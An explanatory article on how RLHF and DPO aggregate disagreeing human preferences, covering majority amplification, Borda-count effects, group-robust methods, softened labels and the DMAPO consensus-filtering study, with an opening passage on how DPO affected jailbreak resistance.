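DPO hardly changed the model's response to plain unsafe requests, but it weakened resistance to jailbreaks with every dataset. In three of the datasets, one model wrote every preferred answer and another wrote every rejected one. Two of these weakened resistance less than the original dataset, which had answers from many models and labels from a judge. Safety therefore didn't consistently get worse when authorship perfectly predicted the label. This is weaker evidence about safety training, because Tülu's training prompts covered general tasks.

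Geng and colleagues suspect that models could learn little about safety from the shared prompts. They add that the result with Qwen 2.5 3B may also have been poor because that model scored only 57.6 on resisting jailbreaks, compared with 71.1 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model whose answers it was supposed to improve on. Learning to prefer the larger model's answers may have made Tülu easier to jailbreak.

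The direction of that contrast can't explain all the losses. Llama 3.2 3B resisted jailbreaks better than Llama 3.2 1B (80.5 versus 74.4), but training on pairs from these two models still reduced Tülu's resistance by eight points. Both Llama models were easier to jailbreak than Tülu had been before DPO.

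## What happens when the sources disagree about what is good?

Pooling judgements from people who disagree usually hides the disagreement. RLHF and DPO both fit a single reward to all the judgements, so the trained policy can give the majority's answer almost every time, even when the majority is small. Developers can avoid some of this by recording who made each judgement. The remedies need more data or more models, and some require someone to decide whose preferences count.

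### How a 60% majority becomes a 98% policy

Suppose 60% of judges prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap that fits their votes is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405. With β at 0.1, the factor exp(r/β) in RLHF's optimum is about 58 times as large for A as for B. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the optimal policy gives A about 98% of the time.

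DPO has the same optimum. Its loss over all the votes is lowest when the sigmoid of the margin is 0.6, so the margin is also 0.405. With beta at 0.1, the two log-ratios are then 4.05 apart, and the model again produces A 98% of the time. Taking a majority vote first and keeping one label per pair makes this worse, because DPO then keeps pushing B's probability towards zero.

The table shows how often the best policy gives A for other settings.

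| Beta | Reference model gives A 50% of the time | Reference model gives A 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the policy matches the votes only if beta is 1 and the reference model is evenly split. They replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied answers, which brought Llama 2 7B closer to its reward model's preferences. Matching the votes isn't always desirable. If 40% of judges thought Sydney was Australia's capital, a policy that matched their votes would give that wrong answer 40% of the time.

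### What the votes leave out

If answer A wins 60% of votes against answer B, that doesn't show how strongly the judges prefer either one. Every judge might prefer A by 0.405 reward points, or 80% might prefer A by 1.09 points while the other 20% prefer B by 5. A wins 60% of comparisons in both cases, but in the second case B has the higher average reward. If the votes are anonymous, the two datasets look identical. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that when there are different types of judge, no method can reliably rank answers by average reward from anonymous votes.

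Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

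Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally common, the pooled reward ranks answers by their Borda count. This measure from voting theory is the average probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers an answer to another one. It depends on where an answer falls in each judge's range of preferences, so it gives little extra weight to very strong feelings. That disadvantages the low-income students, but it also stops a few people with extreme views from dominating. A judge can sometimes gain influence by misreporting a preference, a known weakness of Borda voting.

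Borda and average reward give the same ranking in some cases, such as when the hidden differences act like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. Pooling is then harmless, at least for the ranking.

### How the choice of writers can change the winner

Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implicit reward also follows the Borda count, with each rival answer weighted by how often it appears in the data. The writers can therefore affect which answer wins, even if the judges and their tastes stay the same. In one of their examples, two equally large groups give three answers these rewards:

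| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

X and Y are equally common in the data. DPO ranks Y above X, as the averages do, when Z makes up 2% of the answers, but it ranks X above Y when Z makes up 4%. X beats Z in 57% of comparisons and Y beats Z in only 52%, so adding Z helps X. More data wouldn't correct this, because the result already assumes unlimited data. A developer who adds a model to a pool could change the ranking in the same way.

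To see how often real opinions are this finely balanced, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. The options were survey answers, so the figures don't show how often the problem affects a chatbot.

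DPO can also favour a compromise that nobody strongly wants. In another example, one group gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. A second group reverses the rewards for long and short, and a third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium summaries get 50.3% of the votes against either alternative. If the reference model writes each length equally often and beta is 0.1, a policy that maximised the average reward, less the KL penalty, would write medium summaries about 2% of the time, while DPO's optimal policy would write them 36% of the time.

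### Separate rewards and the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a reward model trained on pooled preferences predicts a minority's choices. GPT-4 simulated users from two groups with different tastes. The reward model predicted one group's choices with 70.4% accuracy when the groups were equally large, but with only 42.0% accuracy, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times larger.

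Their remedy trains a separate reward model for each group without needing to know the groups in advance. It assigns each judge to the reward model that best predicts that judge's choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned judges, and repeats. PPO then trains the policy for whichever group currently has the lowest average reward. In one test with only 50 prompts, this policy beat its starting model in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A policy trained on a single pooled reward won 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were equal in size, and 55.1% and 45.1% when one group outnumbered the other ten to one. The new method apparently used equal groups, so the fairer comparison is with the equal-group result.

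This approach needs several judgements from each person and a record of who made them. *MPO* (2025) adds that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and that balancing competing goals makes training unstable.

The idea of a worst-off group is also ambiguous, because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards could change which group appears worst off without affecting the fit to its votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages of the groups' rewards avoid this ambiguity. They suggest training a reward model for each group, relabelling the pairs by the average reward, and then running ordinary DPO. This keeps DPO's simple final stage but requires training and storing the extra models.

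In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply the worst-off principle directly to DPO. They add the group's name to the prompt and give more weight to groups with a higher DPO loss. (Their abbreviation, GRPO, is also used for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated method.) They tested a version with a similar loss on Gemma 2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries.

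The loss depends only on reward differences, so an arbitrary constant in the reward can't change which group counts as worst off. But a high loss may just mean that a group's members disagree with one another. If they split evenly on every pair, their loss can't fall below 0.693, however much weight the group gets. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method may lower average performance and that it offers little benefit when the groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

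Developers could instead train a policy for each group, but they would have to know which policy each user should get. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes versions of DPO that infer hidden groups and train policies for them together. It warns that choices between two answers may not contain enough information to separate the groups.

The votes can also be combined by a different rule. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study Nash learning, which looks for the policy that does best against its strongest possible opponent. They measure each method by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction the method achieves. For Nash learning, this ratio grows in proportion to how consistently users choose the answers they prefer, and no method can do better if each user makes one comparison. For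 RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in their analysis, the ratio can grow exponentially with that consistency.

### Softened labels

A developer with several votes on each pair can train on the vote share instead of a single winner. With a label of 0.6 for A, DPO no longer pushes B's probability to zero. But the optimum still gives A a probability of 98%, because a label of 0.6 has the same effect as six votes for A and four for B.

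*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) goes further with a method called DPO-PRO. It assumes that the true vote share may be less favourable to the policy's current preference than the recorded share q, by up to √(ρ · q(1 − q)), where the developer chooses ρ. If the policy favours A and ρ is 0.01, the label falls from 0.6 to 0.551, and the optimum falls from 98% to 89%. In this example, if ρ is above about 0.042, the best policy is the unchanged reference model.

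The adjustment is largest for evenly split votes and adds almost no computation. It disappears when each pair has only one yes-or-no label, as most pairs do. Kim and colleagues treat disagreement as uncertainty about one correct set of preferences, and they simulated disagreement by flipping labels. Their method makes the policy less confident, but it can't distinguish a careless judge from a minority with settled views.

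A reward model can represent disagreement by predicting a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, then tested reward models on pairs of safe and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. An ordinary model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. Ranking answers by the low end of their predicted range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. They didn't train a policy with these rewards.

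### Keeping only the examples on which judges agree

Pooling the votes loses information about when the groups agree. In the summary example, all three groups would choose the short summary over the medium one in 6.9% of comparisons, and all three would choose the medium one in 2.5%. The unanimous votes favour the short summary, which has the higher average reward, although the pooled votes narrowly favour the medium one.

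Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO can recover the best policy for the average reward from unanimous votes alone, if one judge of each type votes on every pair and the margin is multiplied by the number of types. In this example, that means discarding the 91% of comparisons that are not unanimous. They also prove that with more than three types of judge, any loss of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every contested vote.

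They tested the method on Llama 3 8B with three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The policy's implicit reward agreed with the true average on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. But they redrew the simulated votes on each pair until all three agreed, so they never had to discard a pair.

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tests a much stricter filter called DMAPO. Mistral 7B Instruct wrote four answers to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of Qwen3 8B scored the answers from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could deduct up to 0.15 points from each score. An answer counted as good if every score was at least 7, and as bad if none was above 4. The scores also had to be close together. Only 1,871 of the 54,236 answers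 passed, 951 good and 920 bad.

Few prompts had both a good and a bad answer, so the researchers trained with KTO, which doesn't need pairs. The table compares the result with seven other methods. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4o scored out of 10.

| Training | Data | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.41 | 52.7% |
| SFT | 10,000 answers | 6.71 | 52.3% |
| DPO | 10,000 pairs | 7.08 | 54.9% |
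| KTO | 20,000 answers | 7.25 | 54.0% |
| ORPO (no reference model) | 10,000 pairs | 7.42 | 54.3% |
| SimPO | 10,000 pairs | 7.23 | 54.0% |
| SPPO (self-play) | 60,000 prompts | 7.28 | 53.5% |
| REINFORCE++ (reinforcement learning) | 10,000 prompts | 7.35 | 53.8% |
| DMAPO | 1,871 answers | 7.50 | 57.3% |

On 129 new prompts, GPT-4o rated DMAPO's answers better than SimPO's in 50.4% of cases and worse in 27.1%. Claude Opus 4.7's ratings were almost the same. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, DMAPO scored 7.80 on MT-Bench, slightly below the untrained model's 7.85. Mistral's score on the maths questions fell from 6.45 to 5.70, possibly because the conciseness judge marked down long derivations.

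The DPO row isn't a fair test of the loss, because that run used UltraFeedback's answers instead of Mistral's own. When Yao and colleagues ran DPO on the filtered answers, it scored 7.35, but only 742 pairs were available. The filter also saved no computation overall. It took 13.8 GPU-hours, including 0.6 for training, compared with 2.0 for ordinary DPO.

Agreement among judges doesn't explain the gain on its own. Without the flaw-finding step, requiring one, two or three judges to approve an answer gave MT-Bench scores of 7.12, 7.22 and 7.24, all below the untrained model. Adding that step raised the score to 7.50, although it reduced the dataset by only 172 answers.

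The judges were also copies of one model applying different criteria, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether people would agree. Replacing them with Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o mini changed more than a quarter of the selected answers but barely changed the results. The method may therefore work with different judges, but different language models can share the same biases. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses a dataset that would allow a test with human judgements. It has 10,461 pairs, each judged by several people, grouped by whether the votes were unanimous, split or mostly tied.

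Most of the answers that DMAPO dropped were probably mediocre rather than contested, since the median variance between the three scores was zero and the average score was about 5.5. But it also dropped some contested answers that matter, such as one claiming that intermittent fasting cures diabetes and prevents cancer. That answer scored 6 for helpfulness, 3 for accuracy and 7 for conciseness, so the filter discarded it instead of labelling it bad. The model therefore got no direct training against a false answer that looked fairly helpful.

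When the judges are people, the contested examples may be the only record of a minority's views. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, warns that treating disagreement as noise silences minority perspectives, particularly in judgements of toxicity and safety. If a developer removes every divided vote between A and B, the remaining data may contain no information about that choice, and the policy will tend to keep the reference model's preference.
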